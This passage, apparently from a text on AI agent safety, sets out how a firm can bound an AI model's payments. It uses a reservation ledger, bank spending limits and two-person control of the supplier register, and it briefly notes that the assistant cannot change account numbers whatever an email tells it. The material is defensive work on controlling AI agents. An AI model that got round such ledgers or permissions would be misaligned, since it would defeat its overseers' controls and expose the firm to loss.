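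### Custody, ledgers and permissions

The budget doesn't have this problem. Suppliers may send false invoices or threaten to sue, but neither takes money out of the account unless the firm's software instructs the bank to pay. A model that lets people do anything is therefore good enough, as long as the instructions to the bank are controlled.

Ciliberto and colleagues work this out for their payment ledger, which reserves the maximum cost of each payment in advance. The bank receives each instruction with a spending limit. For every payment, the argument needs

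amount charged ≤ limit given to the bank ≤ amount reserved in the ledger.

Adding up all payments gives

total charged ≤ total reserved ≤ 5,000.

The last inequality is the constraint that the assistant has to preserve, so adequacy takes one line of arithmetic. Fidelity depends on a few conditions that the firm can examine separately:

| Condition | How the firm can justify it |
|---|---|
| The software reserves the amount before it contacts the bank, and never lowers or deletes an entry | a proof about a short program |
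| Nobody else can send the bank instructions under this budget | an inspection of passwords and access rights |
| The bank never charges more than the limit, fees included | a written commitment from the bank, supported by tests |

With these conditions, the firm no longer needs a complete list of fees. A new 25-euro fee either fits within the limit or makes the bank reject the payment. If the bank allows small overruns, the ledger has to reserve the limit plus the largest overrun. Each instruction also has an identifier, which the software reuses if it repeats a request, so that the bank doesn't pay twice. The protection continues after the contract ends because the ledger has already reserved enough for charges that arrive late.

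The bank's commitment remains an assumption about other people, but a narrow one. The firm can write it into a contract and claim compensation if the bank breaks it. Nobody can make a comparable promise about a market. Ciliberto and colleagues describe an agent that manages investments and may never commit more than a given amount. A ledger can enforce that limit. A rule that the investments may never lose more than a tenth of their value would need a model of prices with a limit on how fast they can fall, and a crash would break that limit. The 2 euros a minute in the exchange-rate example was an assumption of this kind.

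Permissions can be equally narrow. The firm can let only two named employees change an account number in the supplier register, require both to approve each change, and prove that the register's software enforces this. The assistant then can't alter the register, whatever it has read in an email.

The fraudster on the phone can still deceive both employees. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording who is responsible for each assumption that nobody can prove, what reduces the risk, and whether the parties accept the remaining risk. The firm could require one of the two employees to call the supplier back on a number the firm had before the request arrived. This makes the fraud much harder, but the employee still has to judge whether the person who answers speaks for the supplier.
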